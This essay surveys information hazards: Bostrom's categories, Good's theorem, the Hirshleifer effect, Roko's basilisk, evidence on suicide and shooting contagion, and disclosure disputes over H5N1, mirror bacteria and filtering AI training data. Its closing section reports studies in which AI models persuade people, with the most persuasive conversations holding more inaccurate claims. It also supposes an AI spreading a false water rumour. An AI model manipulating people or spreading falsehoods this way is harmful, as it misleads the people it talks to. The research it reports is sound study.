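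### What kinds of harm it does

Bostrom also groups hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an enemy or a competitor, or turn the person who has it into a target. When Stalin's wife killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who refused to sign the false certificate were later executed after a trial on supposedly unrelated charges.

Information can also damage markets and social customs. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer low prices and the owners of good cars don't sell. Some hazards affect only people who reason badly or already hold false beliefs. Others spoil an experience, as when someone gives away a football result. A separate group covers computer systems, and includes both viruses and databases that work as designed but serve a bad government.

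The last and broadest group is harm from the growth of knowledge itself. Many physicists entered their field for the joy of discovery and then found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious each kind of harm is, so his catalogue is no guide to how much information people should withhold.

### Why an ideal reasoner never loses by learning

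Harm from knowledge is puzzling, because a person who learns something could always act as if she hadn't. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a theorem. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was trying to answer why probabilities based on more evidence guide action better than those based on less. The theorem concerns *expected utility*, the average value a person places on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If evidence is free, an ideal reasoner who looks at it before choosing never has a lower expected utility than one who chooses straight away.

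Suppose a resident of the town with the water rumour thinks there is a 20% chance that the tap water is contaminated. If she buys bottled water, she loses 2 units of utility. If she drinks tap water, she loses nothing if it is safe and 20 units if it isn't, an expected loss of 4, so she buys bottled water. The water company then offers her a free, perfectly reliable test. There is an 80% chance that it will show the water is safe, and she will drink it and lose nothing. Otherwise she will buy bottled water and lose 2. The test therefore reduces her expected loss from 2 to 0.4.

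The general proof compares two sums. Let P(e) be the probability that the evidence is e, and U(a, e) the expected utility of act a given e.

Choosing now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a, e)

Looking first: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a, e)

On the first line, the reasoner must choose one act for every possible result. On the second, the reasoner chooses the best act for each result, so each term is at least as large as the matching term on the first line, and so is the total. The two lines are equal only if some single act is best whatever the evidence shows. Frank Ramsey proved a version of this in the 1920s but never published it, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

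The theorem is about averages, so even an ideal reasoner can get a misleading test result. It also rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that observing something does not change it. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Another is that the reasoner is certain she will draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best act.

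Skyrms adds that the theorem fails under some theories of rational choice. In *Newcomb's problem*, a fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box alone and leave the thousand dollars beside it. If she lets you look inside before you choose, you will want the extra thousand as well, whatever you see, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. Followers of *evidential decision theory*, who treat their own choices as evidence about the world, would therefore turn down a free look.

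### Where the theorem stops protecting people

The worst information hazards are consistent with Good's theorem. A burglar who learns that a magnet opens a popular lock is better off, as the theorem implies, but the people who own that lock are now easier to rob.

Knowledge can also hurt the person who has it because of how other people respond to it. For example, a blackmailer can't coerce someone who never reads the threat. Similarly, two traders may deal honestly for years because each wants the other's future business. If they learn which deal will be their last, neither has a selfish reason to be honest in it. That removes the selfish reason to be honest in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first.

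*Relational Communication* (2019) describes how public information can also do harm by making it harder for partners to keep each other motivated. An employee who can't tell slack weeks from busy ones needs to find hard work worthwhile only on average, but one who can tell them apart has to find it worthwhile in each kind of week, which is harder to arrange. The paper connects this to the general result that giving people more information can reduce the number of arrangements they are all willing to stick to.

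Information can benefit each person and still harm the group. Bostrom imagines rock fans driving to the Glastonbury festival one after another and reaching a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a two-in-three chance of remembering the way. In thick fog, nobody can see the cars ahead, so about two-thirds of the fans arrive, the festival starts, and the rest find it by following the music. In clear weather, a driver who sees two cars turn the same way copies them, which starts an information cascade.

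If drivers trust their own memory over a single car, the cascade goes the right way four times in five. Each later driver is therefore more likely to turn the right way than in the fog. But one time in five nearly everyone gets lost together and there is no festival. (Bostrom puts the risk at one in nine, which counts only the first two cars.)

Real people also reason imperfectly. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. What they learned about the wheel was true, but it made their answers worse. Self-control can also fail. A recovering alcoholic who reads a loving description of a fine wine learns nothing false, but may start drinking again.

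Finally, in the proof, information matters only through what people do with it, but some states of mind matter in themselves. Bostrom gives the example of a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter reporting his death reaches her in time, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace, and nothing she can do with the news would make up for it. Some philosophers would still say that her life goes better if she knows the truth about what matters most to her. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which is about what makes a life good.

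### Two farmers and an early announcement

Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) showed that public news can make everyone worse off, even if they all reason perfectly and nobody intends harm. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, although Hatchondo's *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first.

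Two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with even odds for each. A harvest of x sacks is worth √x to either of them, so the first few sacks matter most. If they agree now to split the harvest equally, each is sure of 50 sacks, worth √50, or about 7.07.

Now suppose a reliable forecaster announces who will be lucky before they have made the agreement. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer faces an even chance of √100 = 10 and √0 = 0, so the expected utility is

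½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The announcement lowers both farmers' expected utility, even though it is true and free and they hear it at the same moment. A guaranteed 25 sacks would also be worth 5, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet until they had signed. Hirshleifer concluded that a whole community of cautious people would likewise pay someone with advance knowledge not to reveal it.

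The harm depends on when the announcement comes. Once the farmers have signed, it does no harm, and it can help if it comes early enough for them to act on it. If the unlucky farmer has time to sow another crop that yields more than about 17 sacks, both farmers are better off in expectation with the announcement, even though it still rules out sharing. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one economic model, in which people who know what is coming can protect themselves better but can no longer insure one another.

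A similar problem arises with medical tests. Hatchondo cites a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed declined a free test for the mutation that causes it. One reason not to take the test was that they might lose their health insurance. Governments can remove that reason without suppressing the test, for example by providing health care to everyone regardless of their results.

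The Hirshleifer effect is not a general argument against publishing forecasts. Hatchondo also describes a market in which people hold back from sharing risks because they disagree about what an asset is worth. Better information brings their beliefs closer together and can make them readier to trade.

### Misinformation and ideas that harm the thinker

The line between information hazards and misinformation is blurry, because a true report of a false claim or bad advice can do harm. Bostrom imagines a man named Bob who follows every instruction in a certain scripture, without knowing that one of them is to drink sea water. The advice is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and Bob will come to harm if he finds out. Similarly, "half the town thinks the tap water is contaminated" is an information hazard if half the town does think so, even if the water is safe. A reporter can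 therefore spread a rumour's harm without endorsing it.

Many people use "information hazard" only for ideas that hurt whoever learns them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, calls this a misunderstanding, since the most worrying hazards mainly threaten other people. It suggests "knowledge hazard" for the narrower kind. Most knowledge hazards are ordinary, like bad news and spoilers. A stranger case is a 1997 Japanese cartoon with a flashing explosion that sent 685 children to hospital, though the harm probably came from the flickering light, which can trigger seizures in some people, rather than from an idea.

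In David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT" (1988), a picture destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. The picture is called a basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills. Roko's basilisk, the best-known claim that merely reading an argument could be dangerous, is named after Langford's picture.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* quotes its central claim, that a benevolent, superintelligent AI might one day punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would make people donate more now, which would make such an AI more likely to exist. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so the AI would have most reason to target them, and reading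 the post would put the reader in danger. Roko offered this as a reason *not* to build that kind of AI.

An AI that doesn't exist yet can't send anyone a threat, so Roko relied on unconventional theories of rational choice, one of them devised by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In these theories, two agents who each know exactly how the other reasons can cooperate without communicating. Suppose Alice knows exactly how Bob, who hasn't been born, will make his decisions. If she knows he will punish her for leaving him no money, she seems to have a reason to leave him some, just as if he had threatened her in person.

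Most LessWrong users rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. The AI would do best if people feared the punishment but it never had to carry it out. No human knows enough about a future AI's reasoning to tell whether it would be bluffing. People can also commit to never giving in to blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer with nothing to gain. Nobody has worked out these theories of choice fully enough to prove that such a rule is always best, but the other two objections don't depend on it.

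An unsound argument is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, however frightening it is, because his term covers only true information. The basilisk did frighten people, and Roko reported that one person had terrible nightmares about it, but fear of an imaginary punishment is the kind of harm that misinformation causes.

Yudkowsky berated Roko, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and saw no benefit to readers that could justify even a small risk. The ban made the argument famous. People on LessWrong who understood it couldn't discuss it there, so for years the main account was on RationalWiki, whose editors had trouble following it. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed in the basilisk. In 2014 Slate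 called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

Few people, even on LessWrong, seem to have adopted the belief Yudkowsky was trying to stop, that a future AI would punish them. The story of an idea so terrible that a website had banned it spread much more widely, and people could repeat it without accepting the argument.

Bostrom gives another example of suppression that backfired: *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An enemy who notices an attempt to hide something can also infer that it may be valuable. But we can't conclude from such cases that suppression usually fails, because nobody hears about the attempts that succeed. They do suggest that a quiet deletion would have served Yudkowsky better than a public outburst.

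### An excuse for secrecy

Officials and companies could use the label "information hazard" to hide things that merely embarrass them. Outsiders can't easily object, because they would have to see a secret to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish. Bostrom takes this worry seriously and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people who work with secrets get much of their power from secrecy, and so readily see publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country militarily stronger, even if its rivals were not open.

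Some information is dangerous even if people misuse the label "information hazard". Recognising a hazard also doesn't commit anyone to censorship. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. Researchers can also choose not to investigate a question, and when partial knowledge causes the harm, publishing more may fix it. He adds that the strongest case for complete openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because seeing others make convenient exceptions to honesty could weaken people's habit of being honest.

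Openness can also do harm. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. The study found signs that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts of their meetings would become public.

This defends the concept without justifying every use of it. Convergence Analysis advises against applying the label to a whole field, such as biological research, and would reserve it for cases where there is a specific reason to expect harm. Outsiders can therefore ask who the information would help, and what it would let them do that they can't do already. An honest official can often answer in general terms without revealing the secret, though occasionally the answer would itself be an idea hazard. Honest people can also misjudge the danger. When several of them hold the same secret, the one who worries least can publish it even if the others would not, a problem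 known as the unilateralist's curse.

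## Evidence on dangerous knowledge and the decision to publish

Researchers have measured few of the harms in Bostrom's catalogue. The best-studied case is news coverage of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined studies that counted suicides before and after such coverage. In their main analysis of 14 studies of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by an average of 13% over the following weeks, with a margin of error from 8% to 18%. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

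The total number of deaths rose, so the reports did more than change how people died. But the extra deaths might otherwise have happened later in the year. The review excluded studies that looked more than two months ahead, so it can't show whether they would have.

None of the studies was an experiment, and a celebrity may happen to die in a month when suicides would have risen anyway. Researchers can allow for seasons and long-term trends, and five of the 14 studies also adjusted for other factors. Those five found an average rise of 17%, compared with 12% in the other nine, so the adjustments at least didn't remove the effect. Suicides also rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than of other public figures (8%). A weak economy would not produce that difference, though heavier coverage of entertainers might.

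The true figure is probably a little lower than 13%. Results showing little or no rise were scarcer than expected, which suggests that some went unpublished. The average fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added weaker studies, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same actor. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviews 108 papers and reports that the vast majority support a causal link. Studies with similar designs can share the same flaw, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

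The review found no clear effect of suicide coverage in general. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, which could easily be due to chance. But a celebrity's death produces many articles, so this result is hard to compare with the one for celebrities. If the effect of each article compounds, fifty more articles would mean a rise of about 10%, with a margin of error from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that general coverage is safe, and it mixes harmful stories with helpful ones.

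### Stories about coping

Some true stories seem to protect people. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled six randomised trials with 633 vulnerable participants. Some read or watched a person's account of getting through a suicidal crisis, while others got material unrelated to suicide. Those who got the recovery story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, which would put about 59% of them below the comparison group's average.

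Because these trials assigned people at random, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the celebrity studies. But they measured thoughts, over at most four weeks, and not deaths, which are the more important outcome. They also found no clear change in people's willingness to seek help.

Editors therefore have better options than not reporting a suicide at all. In their guidelines, the World Health Organization and others ask journalists to leave out the method, avoid sensational language and report how people cope. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found that after countries introduced guidelines, reports were 33% more likely to omit the method. Only three studies measured whether suicides fell, which is too few for a firm conclusion. But readers lose very little under the guidelines, since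 hardly anyone needs to know the method to understand the news.

The 13% rise is not a reproduction number, because a celebrity's death reaches millions of people through the news, which is a common source of exposure, and none of these studies traced whether the people who died afterwards influenced anyone else.

### Mass shootings

In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) estimated R for American mass killings from 2006 to 2013, defined as incidents in which at least four people died, not counting the killer. In their model, killings happen at a background rate that drifts over time, and each one briefly raises the chance of another. The best fit was 0.30 new incidents for each mass killing with firearms, and the effect lasted 13 days on average. For school shootings, the figure was 0.22.

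An R of 0.30 is far below the threshold of 1, but it would still mean that about 53 of the 176 mass killings with firearms were imitations. Killings that happened soon after one another were no closer together geographically than others, which fits the idea that people were reacting to national news.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion in shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. Their results don't support that explanation very well, because the contagion estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, but with a margin of error that reached down to zero. The smaller shootings may be just as contagious as mass killings, or neither kind may be contagious.

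The criminologist James Alan Fox objects that such studies never measured media attention. He told The Trace (2023) that outside forces such as economic conditions can also cluster incidents, and that school shootings happen only when school is in session. Towers and colleagues did adjust for the school calendar, and their gradually changing background rate should account for slow economic changes, though not for something that raised the risk for two weeks and then went away.

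*The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) did include news coverage. It found that mass public shootings greatly increased coverage, but that coverage had little effect on later shootings, at least in the short term. *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* (Lankford and Tomek) compared the real dates of mass killings with 500 sets of random dates and found no more short-term clustering than chance would produce. Each random set had 232 dates, as many as there were killings in Towers's full sample, so the disagreement with Towers probably comes more from the method than from the data.

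A University of Illinois study of 323 mass killings between 2006 and 2016 found that the rate stayed steady. This is not evidence against contagion, because a steady rate is what one would expect with an R of 0.3.

Some killers study earlier ones. *When severe violence becomes a script* points out that this is compatible with finding no rise in the number of killings, since the two kinds of study address different questions. Someone already set on killing may imitate a famous attacker even if that attacker's fame did not cause the new attack. The evidence for a short-term rise in mass killings is much weaker than the evidence for a rise in suicides, because there are far fewer incidents to count and the best analysis of news coverage found almost no effect.

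The same paper describes research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that copycat crime is more common in theft and similar offences, where the media supply usable instructions. Most people lack the motive for violent crime, but a few have the motive for mass murder and lack only the means. A scientific paper could matter more to them than a news story.

### Warnings that gave an enemy the idea

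In the late 1990s, American officials repeatedly warned in public that terrorists might use biological weapons. They revealed that a powerful country feared such weapons and thought they were fairly easy to make, though they disclosed no recipe.

In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote a memo that a journalist recovered from a computer in Kabul after the American invasion. According to the memo, the group had become aware of these weapons only because the enemy kept expressing concern about how simply they could be produced. Al-Qaeda then recruited a few people with scientific training and set up a small programme in Afghanistan. The invasion in late 2001 disrupted it, and there is no public evidence that it ever produced a usable weapon. (The anthrax letters sent in the United States that autumn were a separate matter, which the FBI attributed to an American government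 scientist.)

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give an older parallel in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons were useful and started its own programme. Japan later used biological weapons in the Second World War.

The memo is unusually good evidence because the person who acted on the warnings wrote down why. But it doesn't show that silence would have kept al-Qaeda ignorant for long. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and reporters worldwide had also covered the cult's interest in biological weapons. And the warnings were meant to get hospitals and governments to prepare.

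### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and 2018. Mild cases often go unnoticed, so the death rate among all infected people is probably lower. The virus hasn't caused a pandemic because it doesn't spread easily from person to person.

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different method. An advisory board to the US government recommended against publishing their two papers as written. Opponents feared that the details would make it much easier to create a pandemic virus, and many thought the scientists should never have done the experiments. Supporters replied that wild viruses might already be evolving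 in the same direction, and that health agencies needed to know which changes to look for.

Influenza researchers paused this kind of work while governments and the World Health Organization debated it. In March 2012 the board reversed its position after seeing revised versions of both papers, and journals published them within months. Funders later introduced rules for vetting such experiments in advance.

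There is no public record of anyone using the papers to make a weapon, but this is less reassuring than it seems. If the chance of misuse were 2% a year, there would still be about a 75% chance of fourteen years without an incident. The benefit of publishing is also hard to establish, because nobody knows how well health agencies would have monitored the virus without the papers. Lewis and colleagues describe the underlying argument as largely unresolved.

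### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The group feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies to stop it.

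Anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could learn from the article where to look. But its authors thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take large teams and a lot of money. The people likely to build one first were well-meaning scientists, including some of the authors, who had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Since then, scientists have met to discuss which research to rule out, and nobody has announced making a mirror bacterium.

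The case for warning about mirror bacteria was stronger than the case for the warnings that al-Qaeda noticed. Researchers who had never heard of the danger might have made a mirror bacterium out of ordinary curiosity, while a small terrorist group can't build one from a warning. That could change if the work becomes cheap, and by then it will be too late to retract the warning.

### The unilateralist's curse

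One group of scientists decided how to publish the mirror-life warning. Often several people hold the same dangerous information without consulting one another, and any of them can release it. Suppose ten laboratories independently make a discovery that would do more harm than good if published. Each wants to do the right thing, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. The chance of release is therefore

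1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes tends to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased on average. The same problem arises with news of a celebrity's suicide, since only one newspaper has to print the details for them to become public.

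If the ten laboratories voted and accepted the majority's decision, at least six would have to make the same mistake for anything harmful to be released, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000. Even letting the tallest scientist decide for everyone, an example that Bostrom and colleagues use, would cut the risk from 65% to 10%. These figures depend on the laboratories making errors independently. If all ten relied on the same expert, who had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of release would be 10% whether they voted or not.

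People who can't safely consult one another can still allow for the curse. Each can ask what to conclude if everyone else has looked at similar evidence and decided against publishing. In one version of the model, the true value of publishing and the error in each person's estimate both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A person deciding alone should publish if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

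Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour this kind of restraint. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession and argues that lone action has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that a push towards acting alone may have been a useful corrective in more deferential times.

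The same arithmetic helps when publication would do more good than harm. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of seeing that, and any one of them can publish, the information is almost certain to come out. If all ten had to agree, there would be a 65% chance that at least one wrongly blocked it. The sensible rule therefore depends on which mistake is worse. For the design of a weapon, wrongly publishing is usually worse, because a laboratory can publish later but can't withdraw what others have read. For evidence of official wrongdoing, a year's delay may do more harm.

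### What secrecy costs

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and wrote that existing antitoxins didn't work against it. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution until somebody developed a treatment. The secrecy kept out most of the laboratories that could have worked on a treatment, and it prolonged a false alarm. When other laboratories eventually got samples, they found that the toxin resembled known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

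Publication can also prompt people to build defences. In 2001 an Australian team trying to control mouse numbers accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed vaccinated mice. Many people feared someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Some experts thought the team should never have published the paper, while others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that relying on the vaccine alone would be unwise.

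Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it, as LessWrong's ban on Roko's basilisk did. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer whose pictures of the California coast included her house. People had downloaded the picture of her house six times before the lawsuit, including twice for her lawyers, and more than 420,000 people visited the website hosting it in the following month. Writers now call this kind of backfire the *Streisand effect*.

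*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) describes a larger example. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, millions of users got software to evade the block. The software also gave them access to sites that China had blocked for years, where people who had shown no interest in politics started reading about it.

Censorship that people are used to may not provoke them. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to get around the country's internet controls. Access alone didn't lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. They did so only after the researchers temporarily encouraged them to, and many kept doing so after the encouragement ended. Suppression therefore seems most likely to backfire when it suddenly takes away something people already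 use, or when it starts a public fight, which is one reason Lewis and colleagues warn against late attempts at secrecy.

### Weighing a disclosure

Lewis and colleagues ask how much a piece of information would help people with good intentions, how much it would help people with bad ones, and whether some way of releasing it would favour the first group. They reject a single scale from openness to secrecy.

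A fact adds little danger if it is already easy to find, or if the reader would still have to complete several harder steps to make a weapon. The most hazardous piece of information is usually the hardest to discover, and it may be a general technique or a practical skill rather than an experimental result. Information that replaces something scarce, such as money or expert help, is also especially dangerous. The danger can change over time, because a step that needs a national laboratory today may be cheap in ten years.

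The decision to publish also depends on who the adversaries are. A few highly skilled adversaries probably know the easy facts already, so publishing those facts mainly helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled adversaries, even a fact that an expert could work out in an afternoon may be worth withholding, because most of them would never work it out themselves.

For the botulinum toxin, the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, so Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst outcome was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines couldn't stop, so publishing needs a much stronger reason. The bird flu papers are a harder case because the threat could also arise naturally. Withholding them hinders terrorists, but also anyone watching for the same changes in wild birds.

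When the danger is uncertain, they recommend caution because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. But caution can also prolong the uncertainty, as it did in the botulinum case by keeping away the people who could have resolved it. Giving the sequence to a few trusted laboratories would probably have avoided most of the danger and most of the uncertainty. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish similarly note that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring nearly all the benefit of publishing with little of the risk.

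Lewis and colleagues also propose making these decisions before the experiment rather than when a finished paper reaches a journal. By then the scientists need the publication for their careers, and several people may already know the result.

### From journals to AI models

Lewis and colleagues hoped technical jargon and laboratory skills that scientists rarely write down would give some protection, but they doubted it would last. An AI model can explain jargon to a beginner and gather facts from thousands of papers, each harmless on its own. Since 2025, the debate about what to publish has therefore become partly a debate about what AI models should learn.

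In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of several fairly small language models. The models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered ones but did about as well on other subjects. The filtering remained effective even after the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove a model's trained refusals but can't easily restore facts it never learned.

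Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects against a user who has only the model, but much less against one who can already find the right papers. It is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, since one developer may leave its data unfiltered even if ten others filter theirs.

Other AI models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, a model released in 2025 that can generate DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect people. Genetic databases are mostly public, so leaving data out of one model doesn't stop somebody else from adding it.

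This has led some scientists to propose controls on the data themselves. A plan published in Science in early 2026 would keep nearly all biological data open. It would restrict a narrow class of new results, mainly those that link changes in dangerous viruses to how the viruses behave, and approved researchers would work with them on secure computers. The plan focuses on new data because data that thousands of people have already downloaded can't be recalled. Vaccine designers need some of the restricted results, so slow or overly strict approval could repeat the botulinum mistake on a larger scale.

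## How far AI persuasion changes minds

Filtering training data can limit the information a model can give about weapons, but the model can still produce arguments. The water rumour example assumed that an AI system would convince nine hundred of the thousand residents it talked to. Researchers have now measured how such conversations affect people's opinions.

Most of their experiments have the same basic design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI system that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group has no persuasive conversation. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. A ten-point effect could come from nearly everyone moving a little without changing sides, so it doesn't mean one person in ten adopted the idea.

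### Nineteen models and 77,000 people

The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message.

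Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, though they differed only in the training done after the model had learned from its main body of text.

The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies change minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI system, and they wouldn't be subject to a large company's safeguards.

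Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered much less. Giving the models people's earlier opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added less than half a point on average. The AI system in the water example adjusted its case to what each resident cared about, but on this evidence that would have gained it very little.

When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the general instruction to be persuasive. One appeals to the listener's own moral values, and the other, *deep canvassing*, relies on asking about people's experiences and listening. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

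Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations with this combination contained about 22 checkable claims instead of the usual 5.6. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points.

About 19% of the claims across the whole study were mostly inaccurate, compared with 30% in the most persuasive conversations. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because the model runs out of well-supported ones.

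### Voters before an election

People may hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about an obscure policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change opinions about candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned voters to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

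In the United States, the conversations lasted about six minutes. Brewminate reports that Trump supporters there moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a model that favoured her, while Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about ten points towards the candidate they had opposed. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about both candidates.

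David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political advertisement. The advantage seems to hold for newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

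Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so real campaigns might get different results. Knowing this might put people on their guard, but it also means the effects didn't depend on deceiving them about the AI's purpose.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

A political advertisement is a weak comparison for AI because it can't answer questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people instead. Participants discussed British policies by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

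The researchers took several steps to make the human persuaders strong competition for the AI. To find the best amateurs, they ran a tournament with 1,154 contestants and took roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with software that showed how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place.

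| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

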